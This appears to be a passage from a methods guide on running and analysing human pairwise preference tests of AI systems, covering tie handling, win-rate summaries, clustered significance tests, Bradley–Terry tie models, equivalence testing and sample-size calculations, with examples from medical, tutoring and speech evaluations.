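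Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings come closer to models' scores on capability benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the correlation with a broad index of capability fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone made little difference. Benchmarks don't measure everything that voters value, so this doesn't prove that the raw ranking is better, but it doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as "without bias". Their recommendation to publish both rankings is sensible. An experiment that shows raters the same answer with and without bold text would be more informative than either ranking.

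### Blind analysis and developer-run tests

The winner in MedArena's data depends on the analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranks first without adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with adjustment, and GPT-4o ranks first with adjustment when models with few votes are excluded. Each of these choices is defensible, so an analyst who knows which model is which can choose the analysis that favours a preferred model without being consciously dishonest.

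Fixing a written plan before anyone sees the votes removes most of this freedom. The plan should cover the main question, how to treat ties, which votes to exclude and any adjustment for style. Feng and colleagues decided in advance to exclude ratings that took under ten seconds. The plan for the hospital summaries made factual faithfulness the main outcome and included a correction for testing three outcomes at once.

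The analyst should also work with coded labels, but these can fail, as can the blinding of raters. The UCSF study sampled OpenEvidence most often, so anyone who knew the design could have identified it from the counts. It appeared in 742 comparisons, and no other system appeared in more than 539. Because the plan was fixed in advance, an analyst who identified OpenEvidence would have had little room to affect the results.

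When a developer tests its own product, someone outside the company should choose the scenarios, recruit the raters and keep the record of which label belongs to which system. The developer should collect all answers in the same period and by the same route, record versions and settings, and put as much effort into the instructions for rival systems as into those for its own. It should commit in advance to publishing the result, conversations and votes, whichever system wins.

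That commitment has to cover every version the developer tests. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a tutor, all exactly as good as a rival, and collects 100 votes on each. By luck alone, the top-scoring version will win about 58% of its votes on average. If the company reports only that result, blinding the raters and the analyst can't correct for the nine it leaves out.

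## Asking for a preference and reporting wins, ties and losses

The written plan for a preference test should include the exact question, because changing the wording can change which system wins. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) showed this with synthetic speech in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. Trained actors had improvised calls between customers and company representatives from written scenarios. The researchers took 120 of the representatives' turns, each 8 to 30 words long, and had six commercial speech systems speak them, using eight voices per system. Listeners heard the customer's last remark and then two systems' versions of the representative's reply, all through a simulated telephone line, and had to pick one of the two versions.

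The researchers randomly split 455 listeners into two groups. One group always answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other always answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" The listeners were members of the American public, not call-centre managers or other professionals. The table gives the chance that a listener would choose a system over an average system.

| System | Sounds more like a real person | Would prefer to talk to |
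|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

Cartesia, which is not in the table, led on preference and nearly tied with Rime at the top on human-likeness. OpenAI came last on both. The rise for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes in the table were statistically significant. Girard and colleagues tested whether listeners had just answered the preference question less consistently, which would have pulled every system towards 50% without changing the order, and ruled this out.

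They then had 199 other listeners compare the systems with the actors' own recordings. Listeners chose the system over the actor 19% of the time when asked which sounded more human, but 36% of the time when asked which agent they would rather talk to. Cartesia reached 49%, about even with the actors. The researchers point out that a bored or curt representative may sound more human than an enthusiastic one without being the one customers prefer.

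Automatic scores could not replace asking listeners either question. UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, neural networks that predict how natural listeners will find a recording, did not reliably predict which agent people would rather talk to. They also did badly on human-likeness, which is closer to what they were built to predict. Listeners were less likely to judge a clip human if it had a higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 score, and NISQA scores were unrelated to their judgments. All three scored the real actors below every synthetic system.

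The study tested only how the words were delivered in single turns, so it doesn't show how much wording matters when agents also choose what to say. Its listeners could reasonably judge whom they would rather talk to, since call centres serve the public, but professionals might respond to the wording differently.

Some evidence suggests that professionals distinguish between questions. The physicians in the UCSF study ranked Claude and Gemini equal when Feng and colleagues asked "Which response is more factually accurate?" When asked "Which response is more useful for providing high-quality clinical care?", they put Gemini 17 points ahead. Each physician answered both questions about the same pair of answers, which probably made the two rankings more alike than if separate groups of physicians had answered each question.

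If a test asks several questions, their order matters too. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, had raters give an overall preference and locked it before showing them six detailed questions, to stop them from reasoning their way to a preference afterwards. Google's reviewers did the opposite, rating 29 points of teaching before they compared the tutors, so the rubric may have influenced what they valued. Asking for the overall preference first seems better when the purpose of hiring professionals is to learn their own priorities.

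### Response formats

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. Smith and colleagues, for example, told raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one. A rater who sees no difference has to guess. Suppose 50% of teachers prefer tutor B, 20% prefer A and 30% see no difference. If the undecided teachers split evenly, B gets 65% of the votes. But they may favor the tutor with longer explanations or more headings, and the result will then overstate how much teachers like that tutor's teaching.

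A third option, such as "about the same", lets raters who have no preference answer honestly. Researchers who run taste tests still disagree about whether to offer it. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, note that an international standard for paired comparison leaves the option out, but they included it because it tends to give more precise results.

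People report preferences between identical products even when they can answer "no preference". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave consumers pairs of identical potato chips, orange juices and cookies, and a majority stated a preference despite having that option. According to Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, this effect is well established, and its size can depend on the type of product.

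Organisers of an AI test could show some raters the same answer twice to measure how often they name a winner when there is no difference. If 40% of raters name a winner between identical answers, then 45% naming a winner between two different systems is weak evidence that anyone noticed a difference. Whole conversations are harder to duplicate, because an AI tutor replies differently each time. Raters could still compare two conversations with the same tutor, which would show how often they prefer one run to another.

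Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had two people judge each of 175 pairs of restaurant and hotel booking conversations. The raters answered "About the same" in 22% of ratings, far more often than language models did on the same task. They gave the same verdict on 47.4% of pairs, and on 65.1% once the researchers excluded ties. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.19 to 0.30, so having fewer possible answers doesn't fully explain the improvement. Part of the disagreement seems to have been about how large a difference had to be to justify a preference.

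A five-point scale like the UCSF study's records the size of the difference and lets the analyst decide later what counts as a win, which can change a ranking. On ease of checking, Gemini finished 9 points ahead of Claude when any preference counted as a win, but 7 points behind when only "much better" counted. The margins of error are wide enough that the reversal could be due to chance, but an analyst who chose the rule after seeing both results could have put either model ahead. Feng and colleagues had fixed their main rule in advance.

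A school cannot learn from any of these formats whether both tutors are unfit for use. MedArena and Chatbot Arena therefore have a separate button for rejecting both answers. Of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". A format with a single middle option would have combined the two. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* makes the distinction more explicit by replacing the tie with "Both Good" and "Both Bad".

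Raters need a rule for when to choose "both bad", because otherwise its meaning depends on how demanding each rater is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments for training language models, reserves "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that naming a winner would be pointless. If both answers could be improved but neither has a critical error, the rater must state a preference. Similarly, a panel of teachers could reserve "both bad" for cases where they wouldn't let a pupil use either tutor.

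### What a tie can mean

A teacher may call tutors A and B equal for several reasons. A may have explained fractions more clearly while B asked better questions, and the teacher thinks these merits balance. The conversations may have been too similar for the teacher to notice a difference. The teacher may have been too tired to decide, or may not have known enough about the topic. Or both tutors may have left the child as confused as before. If the tutors have equal merits, the school can buy the cheaper one. If both failed, it should buy neither, and if the teacher couldn't judge, it should ask a different teacher to compare them.

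Jepsen and Jensen tested separately whether listeners could hear a difference and whether they had a preference. They played 92 volunteers recordings that four noise-removal programs had cleaned up. In one task, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In the other task, they heard two clips and stated a preference 68% of the time.

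If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, 70% correct answers would mean that they heard one in only about 55% of trials. That is less than 68%, so some listeners probably stated a preference between clips they couldn't tell apart, as the consumers did with identical cookies. This comparison is rough, because finding the odd clip among three demands more memory than choosing between two. Conversely, listeners could distinguish one program's output from the original clean speech more often than chance, yet on average they preferred neither.

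Researchers disagree about whether frequent ties show that two AI systems are close in quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of public arena votes, of which 30% to 40% were ties. The researchers had a language model rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and objectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Arenas usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equal and move their ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues left ratings unchanged after ties, their predictions of later votes became 1% to 3% more accurate, in relative terms.

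*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena are more common between closely matched models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575.

The two results may conflict partly because the studies counted ties differently. In Chen and colleagues' data, ties and "both are bad" votes add up to 35.7%. Tang and colleagues report a similar share of draws, so they probably counted both kinds of vote as draws. Their draws would then include easy questions that both models answered well and hard ones that both got wrong. A correlation can also be strong when the effect is small, because it measures how consistently ties become rarer as the lead grows, not how much rarer. A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good, especially if the questions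 were easy.

Many ties on accuracy in the UCSF study probably came from questions with settled answers, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Two systems that both give the right size are equally accurate on that question, even if one is much better on harder cases. But the study's scale had no "both bad" option, so some ties may have been pairs of wrong answers.

### Four summaries of one result

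When the UCSF physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of match-ups, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the remaining 40.3% ties. These figures combine physicians who saw citations with those who didn't. Four common ways of summarising them give very different numbers.

| Summary | Calculation | OpenEvidence's result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | wins as a share of all match-ups | 45.0% |
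| Win rate excluding ties | 45.0 / (45.0 + 14.7) | 75.4% |
| Win rate with ties as half | 45.0 + 40.3/2 | 65.2% |
| Win difference | 45.0 − 14.7 | 30.3 points |

All four figures are correct, so OpenEvidence could say that physicians chose its answer three times out of four, while a competitor could say that OpenEvidence won less than half the time.

When raters can declare ties, a system can win less than 50% of its match-ups and still be ahead, so the plain win rate can mislead readers. In the same study, Gemini beat Claude on accuracy in 28.5% of their match-ups and Claude beat Gemini in 26.4%, which put Gemini narrowly ahead.

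The win rate excluding ties does not show how often the choice between two systems makes no difference. If tutor B wins three match-ups out of 100, loses one and ties 96, its win rate excluding ties is 75%, almost the same as OpenEvidence's. Yet a school could ignore B's advantage, while a hospital would have good reason to care about OpenEvidence's. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* adds that dropping ties gives a best-case estimate of how easily a test can detect a difference.

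Heart researchers have also argued about how to handle ties. Some cardiology trials compare each treated patient with each patient in the control group, starting with the most serious outcome, and divide the wins by the losses. The resulting win ratio ignores ties. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* argues that this exaggerates the benefit of treatment. In the TRILUMINATE trial, counting half of the ties as wins and half as losses lowered the ratio from 1.48 to 1.28. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, think the adjusted figure offers little insight and recommend reporting the win difference alongside the ratio.

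Their example is a trial of the drug empagliflozin in which 75.6% of pairs tied. The win ratio was 1.25, but the win difference was only 1.9 points. (These figures don't quite fit together, because a ratio of 1.25 with that many ties implies 2.7 points, but the benefit is small either way.)

Counting each tie as half a win gives a score of 50% plus half the difference between the two systems' win rates, so the score and the difference contain the same information. For OpenEvidence, the difference is 30.3 percentage points, which gives a score of about 65.2%. Readers may misread this as the share of physicians' votes that went to OpenEvidence. The score also gives each system half a win when both answers are bad.

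The win difference has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement, because it is zero both when every therapist calls a tie and when half strongly prefer one agent and half the other. It also depends on how readily raters name a winner. Suppose the stronger of two tutors always gets two-thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 72% of votes name one, its win difference is 24 points, but if stricter teachers name one only 57% of the time, it falls to 19 points. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that as voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher in 2024, the share of votes naming a winner fell by about two percentage points a month for unchanged pairs of models, while the share of ties stayed the same.

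Pocock and colleagues' advice to report a relative and an absolute figure together also works well for AI tests. The win rate excluding ties and the win difference make up for each other's weaknesses, and a reader can use them to work out the shares of wins, ties and losses unless wins equal losses. Printing all three shares is simpler. Statistical models that estimate the chance of a tie directly can use the same data.

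### Averages over several opponents

With more than two systems, an average win rate also depends on which opponents each system faced. Suppose tutors A and B are equally good, and each wins 80% of its match-ups against a weak tutor and 40% against a strong one. If A faces the weak tutor in three-quarters of its match-ups and B in only a quarter, A averages 70% and B averages 50%.

The UCSF study showed OpenEvidence most often, so each general model was compared with it disproportionately often. Feng and colleagues corrected for this by giving every pairing equal weight in the averages. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models play a strategy game against each other, but they don't all play the same number of matches or face the same opponents. The paper ranks models by average points, which don't account for the strength of opponents, and checks the ranking with a Bradley–Terry model.

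A Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents, but it can still mispredict the results of a particular pairing. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the overall scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, another version of the same model. It won 65% of their 229 decisive match-ups. Votes between two versions of the same model were generally as one-sided as the scores would predict if the gap between them were 37% larger. A developer deciding whether to replace one version with the next should therefore look at their direct match-ups rather than the difference in their overall scores.

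Sometimes there is no best system. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with three tutors. Suppose teachers could score every lesson from 1 to 5 and always preferred the higher-scoring of two lessons.

| Tutor | Quality of its lessons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 40% of lessons, 2 in 60% | 3.2 |
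| B | 4 in 70% of lessons, 1 in 30% | 3.1 |
| C | always 3 | 3.0 |

A beats B 58% of the time. It wins whenever its lesson is a 5 (40% of the time) and also when its lesson is a 2 and B's is a 1 (18%). B beats C 70% of the time, but C beats A 60% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. More votes would only confirm the cycle, because it comes from the tutors' uneven quality and not from errors by the teachers.

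The ranking of these tutors depends on the method. A has the highest average quality. If every pair meets equally often, B has the highest average win rate, at 56%, and a Bradley–Terry model would also rank B first. However, A usually beats B when the two are compared directly. A school that mainly wants to avoid bad lessons should choose C, which never gives one.

Cycles can also come from differences between raters, even when each rater is consistent. If one therapist ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The UCSF accuracy results had no cycle, since OpenEvidence did better than every other agent and GPT-5.5 did worse than every other agent.

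### What to report

A table of results for each pair shows both unequal opponents and cycles. It should give the numbers of wins, losses, ties and "both bad" votes, because percentages alone don't show how much evidence is behind them. Wu and colleagues published a heat map of the win rates between MedArena's models. The site's 12 models form 66 pairs, so its 1,571 votes average about 24 per pair. A win rate of 70% in one cell might come from 17 votes.

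Readers also need to know the exact question, the answers raters could choose from, and how those answers were counted as wins, ties or losses. If raters used a five-point scale, for example, readers need to know whether "somewhat better" counted as a win. They also need the numbers of raters and scenarios, because 200 votes from 40 teachers represent a wider range of professional opinion than 200 votes from four, and votes on 50 scenarios cover more situations than votes on five.

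A minimum report on the two tutors could read: "Forty teachers each role-played five match-ups between tutors A and B, covering 50 scenarios. Asked 'Which tutor taught better?', they chose B in 96 match-ups and A in 54, called 30 ties and said both were bad in 20. We count 'both bad' as a tie." From these counts, a reader can work out that B's win rate is 48%, or 64% excluding ties, and that its win difference is 21 points. A reader who disagrees with the tie rule can leave out the 20 "both bad" votes, which raises the win difference to 23 points.

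## Testing whether one agent is better

One agent may lead in a preference test by chance. Two equally good agents will rarely receive exactly the same number of votes, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that two equally good agents would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

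### The sign test and the win difference

The simplest test is the sign test, which leaves out ties and treats each remaining vote as a fair coin toss. In the example report on the two tutors, B won 96 of the 150 votes that weren't ties. If you tossed a fair coin 150 times, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be less than one in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for B's lead.

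Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026) report a closer result in *CounselPlex*. CounselPlex is a spoken counselling model that keeps a short note of the speaker's underlying problem, such as a bereavement, and uses it while listening. The researchers compared it with PersonaPlex, the model it is built on, after training PersonaPlex on the same conversations without the notes. Five lay participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each judged the same 20 pairs of spoken replies without knowing which model had produced each reply.

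| Participant | CounselPlex | PersonaPlex | Tie | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5 | 2 | +40 points |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 | +20 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | +15 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | +10 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 0 | +10 |
| All | 52 | 33 | 15 | +19 |

Pooling the votes gives 85 that name a winner, 52 of them for CounselPlex. The test is two-sided, meaning that an equally large lead for PersonaPlex would also have counted, so the probability is doubled:

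p = 2 × P(at least 52 heads in 85 tosses) ≈ 0.0503

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the lead might be. For the win difference, with w and l as the shares of wins and losses among n votes, the usual 95% interval is

(w − l) ± 1.96 × √[(w + l − (w − l)²)/n]

Here the interval is 19 ± 17.7 points, or about 1 to 37. It just excludes zero, while the sign test's p-value is just above 0.05, because the interval uses a normal approximation and the sign test is exact. This disagreement matters little because both calculations share a more serious problem.

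### Votes that are not independent

Both calculations assume that the votes are independent, meaning that knowing one vote doesn't help predict another. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that this assumption holds when a different person makes each comparison but is doubtful when one person makes several. In the CounselPlex study, each participant cast 20 votes and each pair of replies received five votes.

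An extreme case shows how repeated votes from the same raters can distort the result. Suppose half of all teachers always prefer tutors that ask questions and the other half always prefer tutors that explain. If a school recruits five teachers, the chance that all five have the same preference is one in 16. Their 100 votes would then be unanimous, and the pooled sign test would give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰, even though the school has only five independent pieces of information.

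Shared scenarios cause the same problem. If PersonaPlex garbled one of its 20 replies, it could lose five votes. Kim and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.139, so votes on the same pair tended to agree slightly more often than chance. If 0.139 is roughly the correlation between two votes on the same pair, the variance of the win difference is about 1.56 times (1 + 4 × 0.139) what the simple formula gives. The interval then widens to about −3 to 41 points, which includes zero.

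One remedy for repeated raters is to count each rater once. All five participants chose CounselPlex more often than PersonaPlex, and the sign test on these five majorities gives

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The lowest p-value that five raters can produce in this test is 0.0625. Six unanimous raters give 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six raters. If one rater dissents, it requires at least nine, including the dissenter. Kim and colleagues ran this test themselves and rightly call their study inconclusive. But 0.0625 is not evidence that the two models are equally good, because five raters could not have reached significance even if they had chosen CounselPlex every time.

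Counting majorities also wastes information, since participant 1's 13 to 5 counts the same as participant 5's 11 to 9.

### Resampling whole raters or scenarios

The clustered bootstrap keeps the size of each rater's preference. The analyst draws raters at random from the panel, with replacement, until the new panel is as large as the original. Some raters will appear more than once and others not at all, and each appearance includes all of that rater's votes. The analyst calculates the win difference for this new panel, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

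Resampling the five participants in this way gives an interval of 11 to 30 points for CounselPlex. This interval is too narrow, although it looks far more convincing than the sign test. All five participants had positive win differences, so every resample also favors CounselPlex, and the method cannot account for a sixth person who prefers PersonaPlex. The clustered bootstrap needs a good number of clusters. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of steering language models, had only three per comparison and treated its resampled intervals as purely descriptive.

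An analyst can resample either raters or scenarios, and the choice can change whether a result is significant. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each read the same 60 pairs of AI-written short stories without knowing which model wrote each story. Three match-ups between models and six questions gave 18 results. Ten were significant when the analysis resampled story pairs, but only five when it resampled readers. In one match-up, readers preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's 62.9% of the time, and GPT-5 stayed above 50% in practically every resample of the story pairs. But the readers differed so much that a statistical model accounting for both readers and pairs gave an interval of 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes 50%.

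The interval from resampling story pairs shows how the result might change if the same seven students read other stories, while the interval from resampling readers shows how it might change if other students read the same stories. A school whose teachers all took part in a test has little need to generalise to other teachers, so it can resample scenarios alone. A developer who wants to say that teachers prefer its tutor must generalise to new teachers and new scenarios. Even then, the result applies only to teachers and scenarios like those in the test.

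Clusters can also be nested. In Google's arena, about three reviewers assessed each match-up, and many match-ups shared a scenario. Resampling individual assessments would treat three opinions of the same conversation as if they were about three different conversations. Resampling whole scenarios, with all their match-ups and assessments, avoids this, but it doesn't account for reviewers who judged several match-ups.

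Accounting for clustering sometimes makes little difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals written by language models, with six comparisons for each of 200 research contexts. Resampling whole contexts widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but left the ranking unchanged in all 10,000 resamples.

Feng and colleagues resampled questions in their main analysis and physicians in a check. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy and its interval were practically the same in both, but Claude's result moved from −1.5 to −7.5 points and became significant. Changing the resampling unit should affect the width of an interval, not move the estimate by six points. When every pairing has equal weight, the four systems' win differences must sum to zero, because one system's win is another's loss. They do in the main analysis, but in the check they sum to −10.4. The check therefore seems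 to have left out the correction for OpenEvidence's more frequent appearances, and Claude probably looks worse there because it faced the strongest opponent more often.

### Permutation tests

If two agents are equally good, it shouldn't matter which one is labelled A. In a permutation test, the analyst therefore swaps the labels at random, recalculates the lead, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the lead, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed lead.

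Feng and colleagues swapped the labels separately for each comparison, which again assumes that votes are independent. OpenEvidence's leads are large enough that this doesn't matter, but a result close to the threshold might not pass a stricter test.

To account for the clustering of votes by rater, the analyst swaps the labels on all of a rater's votes together. With five raters there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this. Only the original labels and their complete reversal give a lead as large as 19 points, so p is again 2/32, or 0.0625. A t-test on the five win differences gives p = 0.027, but it assumes that preferences in the wider population follow a bell curve, which five numbers are too few to confirm.

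Swapping whole scenarios works the same way. With 20 pairs of replies there are over a million possible swaps, so the p-value can be much lower, but it would apply to these five participants judging new replies, not to new participants.

### A mixed Bradley–Terry model

A mixed model can account for raters and scenarios at the same time. For two agents, it extends the Bradley–Terry formula like this:

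log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + rater + scenario + c × position

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The rater term is positive for someone who tends to favour A and negative for someone who tends to favour B, and the scenario term works the same way. Position is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, so c measures the advantage of coming first.

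The model treats raters' tendencies as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, rather than as separate fixed numbers, and estimates how widely they spread. It does the same for scenarios. If raters differ greatly, the interval for a − b widens, because another panel could easily have preferred the other agent. The result therefore generalises to new raters and new scenarios together. With more than two agents, the model needs a separate tendency for each rater towards each agent, as in the model Girard and colleagues used for synthetic speech.

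The rater term captures how much readers differ in their preference for one agent over the other. In the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the estimated variance between readers was 0.58 on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of 0.76. If an average reader prefers GPT-5 a little over 60% of the time, a reader one standard deviation below average prefers it about 45% of the time, and a reader one standard deviation above average nearly 80%.

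With seven readers, that variance is a rough estimate. The same study's models estimated the variance between story pairs as exactly zero in six of the 18 analyses, more likely because there was too little data than because the pairs were all alike. The simplest mixed models assume that any two votes in a cluster are equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the model's standard error with one calculated directly from the correlations within clusters, since a disagreement between the two is a sign that this assumption is wrong.

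### Adding ties to the model

Because the basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't cover ties, Chatbot Arena's original method counted each one as half a win for both models. Two older extensions give ties their own probability instead. Davidson's model, from 1970, uses the formulas

P(A wins) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + ν√(eᵃeᵇ))

P(tie) = ν√(eᵃeᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + ν√(eᵃeᵇ))

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

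When physicians in the UCSF study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, 45.0% of their votes went to OpenEvidence, 14.7% went to GPT-5.5, and 40.3% were ties. The difference in strength is the logarithm of 45.0/14.7, or 1.12, and ν is 40.3/√(45.0 × 14.7), or 1.57. For two equally strong systems, the model predicts ties in ν/(2 + ν), or 44%, of votes. The physicians ranked Gemini and Claude almost level on accuracy, and 45.1% of their votes on that pair were ties, close to the prediction.

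Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has a different rationale, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace to the limits of perception. A rater calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold η, so

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b − η)))

Fitted to the same votes on OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, this model predicts 45% ties between equals, so these data can't distinguish it from Davidson's.

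Both models worked less well on the much larger set of votes from Chatbot Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Both original models also predict fewer ties as the gap in strength between two chatbots grows, but Tang and colleagues found that ties in arena votes depended much more on the question than on the gap.

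The choice of model often has little effect on the ranking. Cattelan analysed 303 Viennese students' preferences among six universities, first splitting ties evenly and then modelling them with a threshold. The order was the same both times, but only the threshold model gave an estimate of how many students would have no preference between London and Paris (11%). A school can therefore usually find out which tutor is better without a tie model, but it needs one to predict how often raters will have no preference.

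### Many systems and many questions

Feng and colleagues tested four systems on five questions, for 20 tests in the main analysis. If the systems were all equal and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same physicians answered all five questions about each pair, so the tests are related and the true chance is probably lower, but still far above 5%.

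Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whether or not the tests are related. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Feng and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. OpenEvidence's five leads and GPT-5.5's five deficits would pass Holm's method because their p-values were all below 0.001. Claude's deficit of 8.6 points on ease of checking had a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 and would fail.

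The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits exploring many questions to find results worth following up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply either method to every pair of models, which stops users from correcting only for the comparisons they chose to report.

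When a rubric is long, naming one main question in advance is better than correcting for multiple comparisons across every result. Google's rubric of 25 teaching points, applied to five models, would give 125 results, and a correction strict enough for all of them could hide real differences. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* groups the points under five principles, such as managing the student's cognitive load, which leaves far fewer results to test.

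In a ranking of several systems, overlapping intervals don't mean that two systems are tied. In Cattelan's university example, St. Gallen scored 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.062, and the gap of 0.085 would not be significant. But both scores are measured from the same reference university, Stockholm, so they share some of their error. The correct standard error of the difference is 0.043, which makes the gap barely significant. To compare two systems, an analyst should calculate an interval for the difference between them.

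### Showing that two agents are about equal

If a school compares a cheap tutor with an expensive one, a non-significant difference doesn't show that the cheap one is as good, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two tutors.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the school has to show that the two tutors are close. Before collecting votes, it chooses a margin, the largest win difference it is willing to ignore. For example, it might decide that saving half the price is worth a deficit of up to 10 points. It then tests whether the true difference is above −10 and, separately, whether it is below +10, each at the 5% level. Passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval lie between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side. If the school only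 needs to know that the cheap tutor isn't much worse, it can run the first test alone, called a non-inferiority test.

The votes on accuracy are compatible with no difference between Gemini and Claude, but they don't establish equivalence within 10 points. Gemini led by only about 2 points in their match-ups, which included only about 140 votes. Even if those votes were independent, the 90% interval for Gemini's lead would run from about −8 to 12 points, which extends beyond the 10-point margin.

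The speech study has a similar result, with Cartesia winning 49% of comparisons against the human actors (95% interval 42% to 57%). Cartesia would count as equivalent to the actors if the margin were 10 percentage points either side of 50%, but not if it were five. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose the answer, so the margin belongs in the written plan with the question and the tie rule.

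## How many raters, scenarios and votes are needed

The written plan should also set the number of votes, because a test with too few will often miss a real difference. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a difference of that size one time in five.

### Votes for one comparison

Suppose teachers who name a winner choose tutor B with probability p, and that n of them vote independently. If the tutors were equally good, B's share would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore calls a result significant when the share is at least 1.96 × 0.5/√n, or 0.98/√n, away from 50%. B's share really varies around p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). It clears the threshold 80% of the time if p lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

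p − 0.5 = 0.98/√n + 0.84·√(p(1−p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1−p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True preference for B | Non-tied votes needed | Total votes if 25% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,044 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 114 |
| 70% | 47 | 63 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third.

The school should choose the row that matches the smallest preference that would change its decision. If it would pay extra for B only when at least 60% of teachers preferred B, the school needs 194 non-tied votes, even if it hopes the true figure is higher.

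*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports the leads in 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. Half the pairs had a lead of about 82 to 18 or more, which 26 votes would detect with 90% power. But six pairs were closer than 60 to 40, and these typically needed about 500 votes. A developer comparing this month's tutor with last month's should expect a small lead.

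Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 47 non-tied votes, B needs at least 31, or 66%, to reach significance. If the true preference is 55%, any significant result for B will overstate it by at least 11 points.

### Ties and repeated raters

To allow for ties, the organiser divides the number of non-tied votes needed by the share of votes expected to name a winner. Ties made up a median of 11.4% of votes in those Arena pairs, and 21.1% in the close ones. Ties can be much more common among professionals. When the physicians compared Gemini and Claude on accuracy, about 45% of their votes were ties. At that rate, getting 194 non-tied votes would require 353 votes in total.

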